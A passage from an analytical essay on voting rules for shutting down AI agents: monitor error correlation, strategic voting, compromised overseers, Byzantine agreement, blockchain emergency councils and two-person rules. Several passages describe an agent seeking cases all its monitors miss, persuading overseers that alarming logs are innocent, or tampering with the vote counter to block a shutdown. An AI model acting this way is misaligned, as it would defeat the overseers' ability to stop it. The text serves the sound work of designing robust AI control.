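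The size of ρ for human overseers of AI agents is unknown. Measurements exist for AI monitors, and Li and Hai's are the most useful because they treat good and bad cases separately. They tested 28 language models, 20 of them open-weight models from 10 families and 8 accessed through companies' interfaces. The models judged 400 factual claims against supporting evidence, 400 solutions to mathematical problems (half with a planted arithmetic error), 357 programs (157 deliberately broken), and 400 answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each model voted on every item four times, once with output randomness turned off and three times with it on, which gave 174,384 votes in total.

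A majority of three votes from the same model barely improved on a single vote, and the median latent correlation between repeated votes was 1.00. For open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, but it varied widely. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many judges would still have between 21% and 90% of a single judge's error across the middle 90% of measured correlations. A company's choice of models could therefore matter more than the number it combines.

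When Li and Hai chose thresholds, allowing for correlation reduced loss much less than accounting for costs had. The 95% interval for the extra reduction was 0.68 to 2.33 points on their loss scale. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but presumably many of those changes were between thresholds that performed almost equally well. A company short of time should set the threshold from costs first and consider correlation second.

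### Does a second supplier help?

Evidence is mixed on whether buying monitors from different companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, which suggests that better models are converging on the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on shared errors in bad cases after adjusting for capability and task. Even using a different kind of judge may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models err in the same places.

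*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, all nine were wrong together 51 times, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges count as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ at 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2 and three as 1.7, and no number of judges counts as more than 2.6. (φ is the correlation between the right-or-wrong outcomes themselves, so it differs from ρ.) When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

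By the same measure, Kohli's human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the study's three datasets. That is some reason to put people on a panel of AI monitors, but the comparison favors them. Kohli defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so a mistake that most people share could never count as a mistake. The effective number also only summarizes lost information, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* warns against using it to predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

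In all of these tests, the judges graded one short text at a time, and nobody was trying to fool them. An agent that had learned what its monitors look for would seek out the cases on which they all fail, so the correlation between their errors could be well above 0.6 in a dangerous incident. But the judges also all saw the same evidence. A company could give its overseers different evidence, which might lower the correlation.

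The company can give the overseers different things to watch. Arrhenius and Markström point out that negatively correlated errors make a majority more reliable than independent ones do. Suppose each of the three overseers misses 20% of dangers, but no two ever miss the same one. Then at least two of them catch every danger, and neither an any-single stop rule nor a 2-of-3 rule misses a stop. But too much specialisation can prevent a quorum. If a danger appears only in the network traffic and only the evaluator watches network traffic, a stop will never get two votes. The more the company divides up the evidence, the stronger the case for letting each specialist halt the agent alone.

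### Voting as if your vote decides

An overseer's vote is *pivotal* if it changes the outcome, given the other votes. An overseer who cares only about the outcome should vote as though their vote were pivotal, because it makes no difference when it isn't, and that can mean ignoring what they saw.

Suppose that the three overseers vote at the same moment on the evening when the hospital agent collects credentials. The evaluator's alarm alone raises the chance of danger from 1% to 14%. But under any-single stop, the evaluator's vote matters only if neither colleague votes to stop. If the colleagues vote honestly, that means both saw nothing wrong. One alarm and two all-clears have a likelihood ratio of 0.71, which lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.7%. An alarmed evaluator may therefore reasonably decide to let the agent run.

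Under unanimous stop, an evaluator who sees no danger may still vote to halt the agent. The vote matters only if both colleagues have voted to stop, so both must be alarmed. Two alarms and one all-clear have a ratio of 54, which puts the chance of danger at 35%.

This reasoning is harmless if the company has chosen the right threshold. Under a k-of-n rule with honest colleagues, an overseer's vote changes the outcome only when exactly k − 1 others are alarmed. The total is then k alarms if the overseer is also alarmed, and k − 1 if not. Given how the company weighs the two errors, the right threshold is the one at which k alarms justify a halt and k − 1 don't. So if the overseers weigh the errors the same way, each does best to vote honestly.

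The damage comes when the overseers and the company weigh the errors differently. Suppose the company considers a missed stop 1,000 times as bad as a false one and so adopts any-single stop. Its overseers, who have to explain every outage to angry hospitals, act as though the ratio were 20. If alarmed overseers always voted to stop, one overseer's vote would change the outcome only when no colleague was alarmed, and the overseers would then consider stopping more harmful than continuing. If they never voted to stop, a colleague's silence would carry no information, and voting to stop would make sense again. In equilibrium, each alarmed overseer votes to stop 57% of the time, and the panel misses 15.8% of dangerous cases and halts 8.4% of harmless ones. Under 2-of-3, the same overseers would vote honestly, and the panel would miss 10.4% of dangerous cases and halt 0.7% of harmless ones.

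The company lowered the threshold to catch more dangers, but it ended up with more missed dangers and more false stops. It could raise the threshold again, but it would do better to stop punishing people for false stops, so that their incentives match its own.

### The jury version and its critics

The best-known treatment of pivotal voting, *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), models jurors who must all agree before they can convict. In the model, this requirement makes both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, although it is usually defended as protecting the innocent. A juror who is leaning towards acquittal can reason that their vote matters only if the other eleven vote to convict, and that eleven people are unlikely to be wrong, and so vote to convict as well. The risk to an innocent defendant can even grow with the size of the jury. Many other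 rules, including simple majority, do much better.

Conviction corresponds to halting the AI, so this is an argument against requiring a unanimous vote to stop. If the hospital agent's overseers and the company all put the cost ratio at 20, an overseer voting strategically under unanimity votes to stop about 13% of the time even when unalarmed. This raises the false-stop rate about fortyfold, though only to 0.5%, and lowers the missed-stop rate from 48.8% to 43.8%. Strategic voting partly makes up for a bad rule, but the overseers would do far better with 2-of-3.

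Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), brings the model closer to a real courtroom by allowing a mistrial when the jurors fail to agree and, separately, by letting them communicate to a limited extent before they vote. With either change, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, so no juror gains by voting dishonestly while the others vote honestly. Unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule. The mistrial helps because a lone vote to acquit no longer frees the defendant.

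That defence doesn't apply well to an off-switch. A hung jury leaves the question open for another trial, but when three overseers can't agree, the agent stays on or off depending on the default, and a running agent can do harm while they argue. The equivalent of a mistrial would be a third outcome for a split vote, such as cutting off the agent's access to credentials until the overseers have reviewed the case again.

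*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people vote against their own evidence in this way. Volunteers in groups of three or six each received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Theory predicted that, under unanimity and without discussion, someone whose clue pointed to innocence would vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% in a group of six. The volunteers did so 36% and 48% of the time, a smaller increase than predicted. The theory did worse on verdicts, because groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

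*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, a later experiment with larger juries, also reports that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) did not tell volunteers how reliable the clues were, which is closer to an overseer's situation, and still found strategic voting. None of these experiments involved trained staff or high stakes, but they make it reasonable to expect some of the distortion in the any-single example above, though probably not all of it. Having overseers vote in turn may not remove the distortion, since in theory a sequential vote can have the same equilibrium as a simultaneous one.

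A ballot that separates "I'm against this" from "this must not happen" may reduce it further. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared unanimity with a majority rule that makes this distinction by also letting any voter cast a veto, and the second rule did better. For the hospital agent, an ordinary stop vote could count towards a quorum of two, while an emergency stop vote halts the agent at once. A mildly worried evaluator then has an option between shutting down the whole system and saying nothing. Bouton and colleagues also found that the description of the veto affected how people used it, so a company should test the wording of its buttons.

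### The unilateralist's curse

Alarmed overseers stop the AI less often if they reason about pivotality, but may stop it too often if they follow their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which each member of a well-meaning group can take some step alone, so the person who most overestimates the value of the step decides for everyone. For example, a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, when plenty of other people could have done the same but hadn't.

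In one model, unbiased and unselfish people each estimate the value of a step, with independent random errors, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single person wrongly acts 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. First, people can share their data and reasoning until they agree. Second, each person can demand stronger evidence as the group grows, because anyone who acts alone is the most optimistic member. In one version of the model, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Third, people can keep their own opinions but defer in action, by following existing laws or customs,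 holding a majority vote, or acting on their best guess of how such a vote would turn out. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse afflicts only people who act naively on their own impressions. Suppose fifteen people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, good and bad steps are equally likely, and both kinds of error are equally serious. If everyone with a favourable impression acts, the group will take 99% of bad steps. If they each consider that their choice matters only when nobody else acts, they act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time, and the group takes 43% of bad steps and passes up 18% of good ones. This is better, but a simple majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

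### When the curse applies to stopping

Bostrom and colleagues extend the unilateralist's curse to cases where a single member can block a group's plan, as at the UN Security Council. An overseer who halts an AI that everyone else wants to keep running fits this description, so a rule that lets any one overseer stop the AI seems subject to the curse by design.

The curse is an excess of stops over the best number, and the time to account for it is when choosing the threshold. A company that lets any single overseer stop the agent, because a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false one, has already accepted extra false stops in exchange for fewer missed ones. If its evaluator then reads about the curse and decides to halt the agent only when a majority would agree, the rule becomes 2-of-3 without anyone having chosen that, and missed stops rise from 0.8% to 10.4%.

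The worry is justified where nobody chose the threshold. A developer, a cloud provider, a customer and two regulators might each be able to shut down the same system because each built or demanded its own switch. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate, these five would halt a harmless system in 23% of reviews, and every additional switch would raise that percentage.

Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is worse when a step cannot be undone, although reversible steps can still waste effort and lead to a tug-of-war. Hospital staff can usually restart a halted agent, but nobody can recall leaked patient records. The curse is therefore more dangerous when one overseer can keep an AI running than when one overseer can stop it. Under unanimous stop, the decision falls to the most optimistic of the three, who is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

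Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed the principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects the principle on those grounds. Bostrom and colleagues suggest instead that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have done good by offsetting a strong pressure to conform. They accept that more conformity makes things worse where such a pressure already exists.

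That pressure probably exists with off-switches, because the person who halts an AI has to justify the interruption, while letting it run is usually easier. If a company's staff already hesitate to stop anything, it doesn't need to teach them to defer more.

### Waiting for someone else to act

Part of that hesitation comes from believing that other people are present. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. Psychologists call this effect *diffusion of responsibility*.

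Under any-single stop, only one person needs to act. If five people each act with probability 31%, independently, the chance that at least one does is 84%. For two people at 62%, it is 86%. The victim was about as well off with five listeners as with one. The same would be true at the hospital if having two colleagues lowered each overseer's detection rate from 80% to about 42%. Three such overseers would together catch 80% of dangers, the same as one who felt solely responsible.

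The bystander effect doesn't always occur. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and that intervention was more likely when more people were present. But bystanders at a street fight can see both the danger and each other. An overseer reading an ambiguous log at home is more like the students on the intercom, who couldn't tell what anyone else was doing.

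That uncertainty also undermines the reasoning about pivotal votes. The figure behind the evaluator's alarm fell from 14% to 0.7% because two colleagues had looked and seen nothing. If one is asleep and the other hasn't opened the logs, their silence isn't evidence and the figure is still 14%. "If this were serious, someone would have stopped it by now" is a sound inference only when someone has checked. An easy remedy is for the system to show who has reviewed the case and to record "looked and found no problem" separately from no answer. The company can also require one named overseer per shift to record a decision, without taking away the others' power to halt the agent.

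### Whether to confer before voting

If all three overseers honestly shared everything they saw and weighed the errors in the same way, the threshold would hardly matter, because each would reach the same conclusion from the same three readings. With a missed stop 1,000 times as bad as a false one, a single alarm would persuade all three to vote to stop, so the agent would halt even under a rule that required a unanimous vote. This is why communication makes unanimity work so much better in Coughlan's model.

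Honesty is harder when overseers want different things. An engineer who dreads outages has a reason to play down a worrying log, and an evaluator who would halt at the slightest sign has a reason to exaggerate one. Coughlan later showed that, in the standard jury model, members won't all share their information fully and honestly before the vote if they might still disagree once everything is known. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, changed the model to capture how consistent the members' information is, and found that honest sharing is then possible in many committees that might still disagree afterwards. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people have thought.

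Talking can also create the shared errors described at the start of this section. In the credentials example, the engineer and the safety colleague think that a backup job explains the credentials. If one of them has opened the job's configuration and found the credentials listed there, the evaluator should hear about it and probably change their vote. If both have only read the same log and found the backup story plausible, their agreement gives the evaluator no new evidence. The evaluator may still give way to two confident colleagues, and social pressure then turns any-single stop into majority rule.

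The overseers should write down their votes before they talk, then share their findings before their opinions. The company can use the written votes to measure error rates and correlations, which it can't do with only the final tally.

When any single overseer can stop the agent, whether the overseers confer before or after a stop vote should depend on how quickly the agent could do harm. If it could copy the patient database in ten minutes, the first stop vote should halt it at once, and the overseers can confer while it is off. If it is collecting one extra password a day, they can confer for an hour before voting.

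## Guarding against compromised overseers

An overseer who misreads a log or dreads an outage is still more likely to vote to stop on a dangerous evening than on a harmless one, but a compromised overseer may not be. Someone who steals the evaluator's password can vote to halt the hospital agent every evening, either as sabotage or to demand money for leaving it on. An engineer who has taken a bribe, or who expects to lose a promotion over the next outage, may never vote to halt it. The agent could also cause this by persuading the engineer that every alarming log entry has an innocent explanation. An overseer who always votes to stop is a *permanent stopper*, and one who never does is a *permanent refuser*.

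A compromised overseer who always votes to stop the agent is easy to notice. An honest overseer with a 5% false-alarm rate has only a one in 8,000 chance of voting to stop a harmless agent three days in a row, so the company should be suspicious within a week. An overseer who never votes to stop is harder to notice, because an honest overseer who saw nothing wrong would vote the same way. The company might notice the missing false alarms, since an honest overseer has only a 1% chance of going 90 days without one. But a careful compromised overseer would cast a few stop votes on quiet evenings and still refuse when the agent needed to be stopped.

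### How many compromised votes a rule can withstand

Suppose that c of the n overseers collude and the company doesn't know which ones. If all c vote to stop, they can halt the AI by themselves unless the rule requires more than c votes, so k must exceed c. If all c refuse, the other n − c overseers must be able to reach the threshold without them, so k can be at most n − c. Together, these conditions give:

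c + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − c

A value of k can satisfy both conditions only if n is at least 2c + 1. Three overseers can withstand one compromised overseer, but only under 2-of-3. Five can withstand one under 2-of-5, 3-of-5 or 4-of-5, and two only under 3-of-5. A company that worried only about overseers refusing to stop the AI would need just c + 1 overseers and any-single stop, since one honest overseer could then halt it.

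The condition guarantees only that the colluders can't settle the outcome alone. The error rates still depend on the honest overseers. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, they are:

| Rule | Everyone honest: missed / false | One permanent refuser: missed / false | One permanent stopper: missed / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-single stop (1-of-3) | 0.8% / 14.3% | 4% / 9.8% | 0% / 100% |
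| Quorum stop (2-of-3) | 10.4% / 0.7% | 36% / 0.3% | 4% / 9.8% |
| Unanimous stop (3-of-3) | 48.8% / 0.01% | 100% / 0% | 36% / 0.3% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.7% / 2.3% | 2.7% / 1.4% | 0.2% / 18.5% |
| 3-of-5 | 5.8% / 0.1% | 18.1% / 0.05% | 2.7% / 1.4% |

A permanent stopper makes the any-single stop rule useless, and a permanent refuser does the same to unanimity. The 2-of-3 rule still works with either one on the panel, but less reliably. With a refuser, the agent is stopped only if both honest overseers vote to stop it. They both miss 4% of dangers, and only one of them notices another 32%, so the panel fails to stop the agent in 36% of dangerous cases, as the table shows. With a stopper, a false alarm from either honest overseer is enough to halt a harmless agent. An attacker who knows whether the agent is dangerous can do both kinds of damage with one vote, by refusing on dangerous evenings and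 voting to stop on all the others.

The 2-of-5 rule copes much better with a refuser, because the two stop votes can come from any of four honest people. Suppose again that danger is present in 1% of reviews and that a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, which counts as one unit of loss. When everyone is honest, 2-of-5 loses 90 units per 1,000 reviews, and any-single stop with three overseers loses 221. One refuser on each panel raises the losses to 286 and 497, and one stopper raises them to 200 and 990. A company that can find five competent overseers does better with 2-of-5 in all three cases. But two stoppers could halt the agent whenever they liked, and a company worried about that needs 3-of-5, which misses more dangers.

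### What it takes to prevent a stop

If k of n overseers must agree to stop the AI, someone who wants to keep it running has to win over n − k + 1 of them, leaving too few to reach k. With three overseers, that means all three under any-single stop, two under 2-of-3, and one under unanimity. If a briber has an independent 30% chance of winning over each overseer, the chance of blocking the stop is 2.7% under any-single stop, 21.6% under 2-of-3, and 65.7% under unanimity.

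Those figures hold only if the remaining overseers never overlook the danger. If they miss the usual 20% of dangers, each overseer votes to stop a dangerous agent only 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the time. The three rules then fail to stop the agent in 8.5%, 41% and 82% of dangerous cases.

The order is reversed for an attacker who wants to force a stop, who succeeds 65.7% of the time under any-single stop, 21.6% under 2-of-3 and 2.7% under unanimity. Adding overseers can make forcing a stop easier. Under 2-of-5, an attacker needs only two of the five overseers and succeeds 47% of the time. Under 3-of-5, an attacker has a 16% chance of forcing a stop and the same chance of blocking one.

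A briber has to approach people one by one, but an AI can send the same explanation to every overseer. If that explanation convinces everyone 30% of the time and otherwise convinces nobody, the AI blocks the shutdown 30% of the time under every veto rule. It is therefore worth having at least one overseer who never reads the AI's messages and judges only from records the AI can't write to.

### When nobody can be trusted to count the votes

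The 2c + 1 condition assumes that all the votes go to a single counter, which adds them up correctly and halts the AI if the vote requires it. If the AI can tamper with the counter, it can change the outcome without persuading any overseer.

The company could avoid needing a single vote counter by running copies of the agent at three sites, with an overseer at each who collects the votes and can switch off that site's copy. But a compromised overseer can then send different votes to different colleagues. Suppose the rule is 2-of-3, the engineer votes to stop, and the safety colleague votes to continue. A compromised evaluator sends a stop vote to the engineer and a continue vote to the safety colleague. The engineer counts two stop votes and switches off one copy, but the safety colleague counts only one and leaves another copy running.

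Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, showed that comparing messages can't always reveal who is lying. In their problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. No procedure can guarantee this with three people and one traitor. Suppose one lieutenant receives an order to stop, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander's order was to continue. The first lieutenant can't tell which of them is lying, and has to stop because the commander might be loyal. By the same reasoning, the other lieutenant has to obey an order to continue, so a treacherous commander can send them opposite orders and have both obeyed.

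Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 people. If 3m people could do it, three people could each play the parts of m of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. With four people and one traitor, it is enough for the lieutenants to tell each other what the commander said and each follow the majority of the three reports. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant has at least two correct reports. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same conclusion.

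This limit applies when a sender can say anything and deny it later. If nobody can forge signatures, the lieutenants can show each other a commander's conflicting orders, and Lamport and colleagues prove that the loyal ones can then agree however many traitors there are. Overseers who sign their votes therefore don't need a panel of 3c + 1, but they still need 2c + 1, because signatures don't prevent k colluders from voting to stop. An overseer whose key has been stolen counts as compromised. The proofs also assume that messages arrive and that people can tell when one is missing, so the overseers must agree in advance how to count a missing vote.

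Under a 2-of-3 rule, a compromised overseer who refuses shutdown keeps a dangerous agent running whenever the two honest overseers disagree, which they do in about 32% of dangerous cases. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision could then be called bad. That argument doesn't hold for an off-switch, because leaving a dangerous agent running is a bad decision even when the honest overseers are divided.

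### Emergency powers on blockchains

Blockchain projects have had to set stop thresholds with attackers in mind, because their software holds money and anyone can read its rules. MakerDAO, later renamed Sky, ran a lending system that issued a digital currency called Dai. Holders of its MKR token voted on changes. MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown Module let a minority of holders shut everything down. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* says the module was meant for use against a critical bug or a malicious majority. Holders voted for a shutdown by depositing tokens, which they lost for good. Once the deposits reached a threshold, anyone could trigger the shutdown.

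In May 2022, MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold* (2022) put to a vote an increase in the deposit needed to trigger an emergency shutdown, from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* examined whether anyone could profit from a malicious shutdown once the higher threshold was in force. In its example, an attacker borrows 110,000 MKR, sells it at $1,500 a token, triggers the shutdown and buys the tokens back at $75, making about $157 million. But the 150,000 MKR deposit costs $225 million, so the attacker loses about $68 million. Under the old threshold, the deposit would have cost $150 million and the attacker would have made almost $7 million.

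The analysis estimated that ten separate wallets would have to combine to reach the threshold, although one owner might hold several and a state-backed attacker might not care about the cost.

Making a stop vote expensive also deterred honest holders. Anyone who learned of a critical bug would probably do better to sell their MKR than to destroy it. Deposits were visible, and Sky's documentation warns that a majority could see a shutdown coming and disable the module first. It advises holders to coordinate in secret. The vote in MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) set out to close a gap in the module's powers by letting it remove the majority's authority over three more of the system's contracts.

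The threshold analysis raised the option of abolishing the module, partly because nobody was sure when a shutdown would be legitimate. MakerDAO voted on another increase in the threshold in November 2024, then disabled the module in May 2025 by setting the threshold to infinity. The package that made this change, MakerDAO's *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025), also moved voting to a new token and added Protego to the system's registry. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Protego Smart Contracts* (2025) describes Protego as a standard way to cancel proposals that are waiting to take effect. Wrongly cancelling one proposal does much less harm than wrongly shutting down the whole system.

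Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, gives its emergency powers to an elected Security Council of twelve. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets any nine members change the network's software immediately in an emergency, so eight colluding members can't do this alone, and the council can still act if three refuse. The constitution recommends that no organisation have more than three associates on the council, which equals n − k, so that none can veto a decision.

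Until 2024, seven of the same twelve members could make routine changes after a delay. The nine-vote procedure was supposed to protect the network if those seven made a malicious change, but only five members would have been left to oppose them, too few for nine votes. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) raised the lower threshold to nine for this reason, and to keep the network's security rating. An AI company would make the same mistake if its off-switch needed three votes out of five but any two engineers could shut down the same servers through a maintenance account. An attacker who wanted to halt the AI would then need only two people.

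Nine members can act fairly quickly. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an upgrade the council completed about two hours after hearing of the problem. In May 2026, members took 40 minutes to sign and execute a fix once it was ready, but almost three days had passed since the first alert (Arbitrum Security Council, *Security Council Emergency Action*, May 2026). Even two hours would be too slow if the hospital agent could copy the patient database in ten minutes.

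In April 2026, the council also used its powers against thieves, freezing about 30,766 ether held by whoever had exploited KelpDAO, another blockchain project (Arbitrum Security Council, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2026). To do this, it briefly added a function to the network's software that could impersonate an account's owner. Most users who replied to the announcement approved, but several asked what would prevent the council from doing the same in a less clear case, since it had published no criteria.

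Only a vote of token holders can release the frozen money, and the vote usually takes at least 42 days. After a hack of the exchange Binance in October 2026, the council froze more assets, and by early December the vote to return them had passed its quorum, with 160.6 million tokens in favour against a required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The voting requirement limits what the council does with the money, but nine corrupt members who can rewrite the software could presumably have sent it to themselves.

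A lower voting threshold is safer when the overseers' power is narrower. ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for blockchain addresses, has a council that can act with four of its eight members, but the council can only cancel malicious proposals. Four corrupt members could obstruct the organisation but couldn't take its money. An AI company could likewise let its overseers halt an agent but not change its instructions or read its data.

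These cases are good evidence that a large quorum can work in an emergency, but weaker evidence that it can resist corruption, because none of the council's actions involved a corrupt member. Stolen money in a known account is also much easier to recognise than a dangerous agent.

### The off-switch as a target

An off-switch gives attackers a way to shut down something that people depend on. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a July 2026 op-ed by lawyers and technologists, makes this argument against a bill in the US Congress that would require AI companies to build one. It predicts that a mandated switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure without fixing the problem its supporters worry about, and it favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

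If every hospital in a country used the same agent, whoever controlled its off-switch could shut it down everywhere at once, when hospitals needed it most. That would do far more harm than an ordinary mistaken shutdown, such as one that delays a backup.

How much this matters depends on how much good the switch does. Suppose a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary false one. If danger is present in 1% of reviews, a company with no off-switch should not run the agent, and it would lose 990 units per 1,000 reviews by not running it. With an off-switch and a 2-of-5 rule, it loses 90. The switch is worth having unless attackers can use it to do more than 900 units of damage over the same period. But if danger is present in only one review in 10,000, the company would run the agent even without a switch, and having one prevents only about 77 units of loss per 1,000 reviews. A single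 malicious shutdown 100 times as bad as an ordinary false stop would cancel the benefit of about three and a half years of daily reviews. The op-ed's argument is strongest for AI systems that are rarely dangerous and that many people rely on.

An attacker needs k votes to force a stop, so the danger is greatest when a single credential is enough. If the attacker wins over each overseer 30% of the time, requiring votes from two of the hospital's three overseers instead of any one cuts the chance of a forced stop from 65.7% to 21.6%. A higher threshold also makes it easier to block a stop, so a company should consider both kinds of attack before raising it.

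A second reply is that most AI systems already have an off-switch, because somebody can cut the power or close the cloud account. A law could replace a switch that one administrator controls with one that needs several votes. This works only if the company removes the administrator's access. Otherwise, the new switch gives attackers a second way in.

A company can have both resilience and an off-switch. Hospitals that can work for a night without the agent lose less from a malicious or mistaken stop, so they can accept a lower threshold for shutdown. Separate keys for each hospital would also keep one theft from halting the agent everywhere, but they would slow the response when the same fault affects every copy.

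On balance, the argument supports protecting the switch and limiting how much one use of it can shut down. It justifies having no switch only where a malicious stop would be very harmful and the AI itself poses little danger. MakerDAO could disable its module partly because its members struggled to say when they would need it, but a company whose agent has access to patients' records can easily describe a situation where it would need a switch.

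### Keys, replacements and records

In the formulas, n is the number of votes under separate control, so each overseer needs their own key, device and way of recovering a lost key.

Overseers also need to understand what they are approving. L2BEAT, which rates networks like Arbitrum, explains its votes in *Security Council Elections*. It looks for candidates who can check for themselves what they are signing, have a public reputation to lose, and have no connection to Arbitrum's main developer or its foundation. For the April freeze, contributors to the network prepared the transaction and the council verified it before signing. If council members had signed without checking, the people who prepared the transaction would in effect have made the decision alone, despite the nine signatures.

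The rules for replacing overseers should be at least as hard to abuse as the stop rule. A manager who can replace two of the three overseers with friends controls a 2-of-3 vote. Arbitrum removes a council member only if nine members agree, or if at least five sixths of the votes cast by token holders favour removal and turnout is high enough.

When one of three overseers leaves, a 2-of-3 rule requires both remaining overseers to agree, so either one can block every shutdown. The company should have a trained substitute ready, and should replace overseers who have stopped responding as well as those it suspects of being compromised.

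Finally, the company should record every vote, every review that ended without a stop vote, and every change of key or membership in a log that neither the overseers nor the agent can edit. The company can then spot an overseer who has gone months without a false alarm and, after a missed stop, find out who looked at the case and voted to continue.

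## What two-person rules and safety trip systems show

Armed forces, power stations, factories and airlines have long had rules for how many people or instruments it takes to start or stop something dangerous. A rule that protects people in one setting can endanger them if copied to another, depending on which action needs the votes and what happens if nobody votes.

| Practice | Act that needs votes | Votes needed | If nobody votes |
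|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a US Minuteman missile | Starting | Two crews of two officers | The missile stays in its silo |
| Automatic shutdown of a reactor | Stopping | Often two of four sensor channels | The reactor keeps running |
| Toyota's production-line cord | Stopping | One worker, unless the problem is solved in time | The line keeps moving |
| Stop-work authority on a drilling rig | Stopping | One worker | The job continues |
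| Abandoning a landing | Stopping | Either pilot | The aircraft lands |

Only the missile crews vote to begin the dangerous act. In the other four cases, the votes end a process that is already under way, like the hospital agent's work.

### Two keys for a missile

Under the US military's *two-person rule*, nobody handles a nuclear weapon or its launch codes alone. The officers who control the Minuteman III, a land-based nuclear missile, work in pairs (Stars and Stripes, 2025). To send a launch command, both have to turn their keys and several other switches at the same moment. According to the National Park Service, the key switches at Delta One, a former launch centre, were 12 feet apart, so one officer could not turn both at once.

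Either officer can therefore prevent the launch by doing nothing. The rule is protective because the dangerous act needs both votes and the default is safe.

Suppose the hospital company copies this arrangement by giving two overseers a key each and requiring both keys to halt the agent. That is a unanimous stop, so either overseer can keep a dangerous agent running by doing nothing. Requiring the second key reduces protection, because at the usual detection rate of 80% the pair misses 36% of dangerous cases, compared with 20% for one overseer alone.

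To copy the protection of a two-person rule, the company would have to require both overseers to authorise the agent to run. Either one could then halt it, and the pair would miss only 4% of dangerous cases but falsely stop about 10% of harmless ones. The company could also require two people to approve particular acts, such as exporting the patient database, which is the closest equivalent to launching a missile.

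### Always and never

A weapon that cannot launch is easy to build but useless as a deterrent. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan says American leaders demanded forces that would always be effective, even after a devastating attack, and would never have a serious accident or an unauthorised launch. The Air Force calls these requirements "positive control" and "nuclear surety", as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*. The Fletcher Committee's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) called the proper balance between safety and use a fundamental question that nobody had yet answered.

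Minuteman combines launch votes with *inhibit commands*, which cancel a launch. When the two officers in a launch centre turn their keys, they cast a single vote. The missile launches promptly only if a second crew also votes to launch. According to Wiese, one crew cannot block an authorised launch, because several other centres can override its inhibit command.

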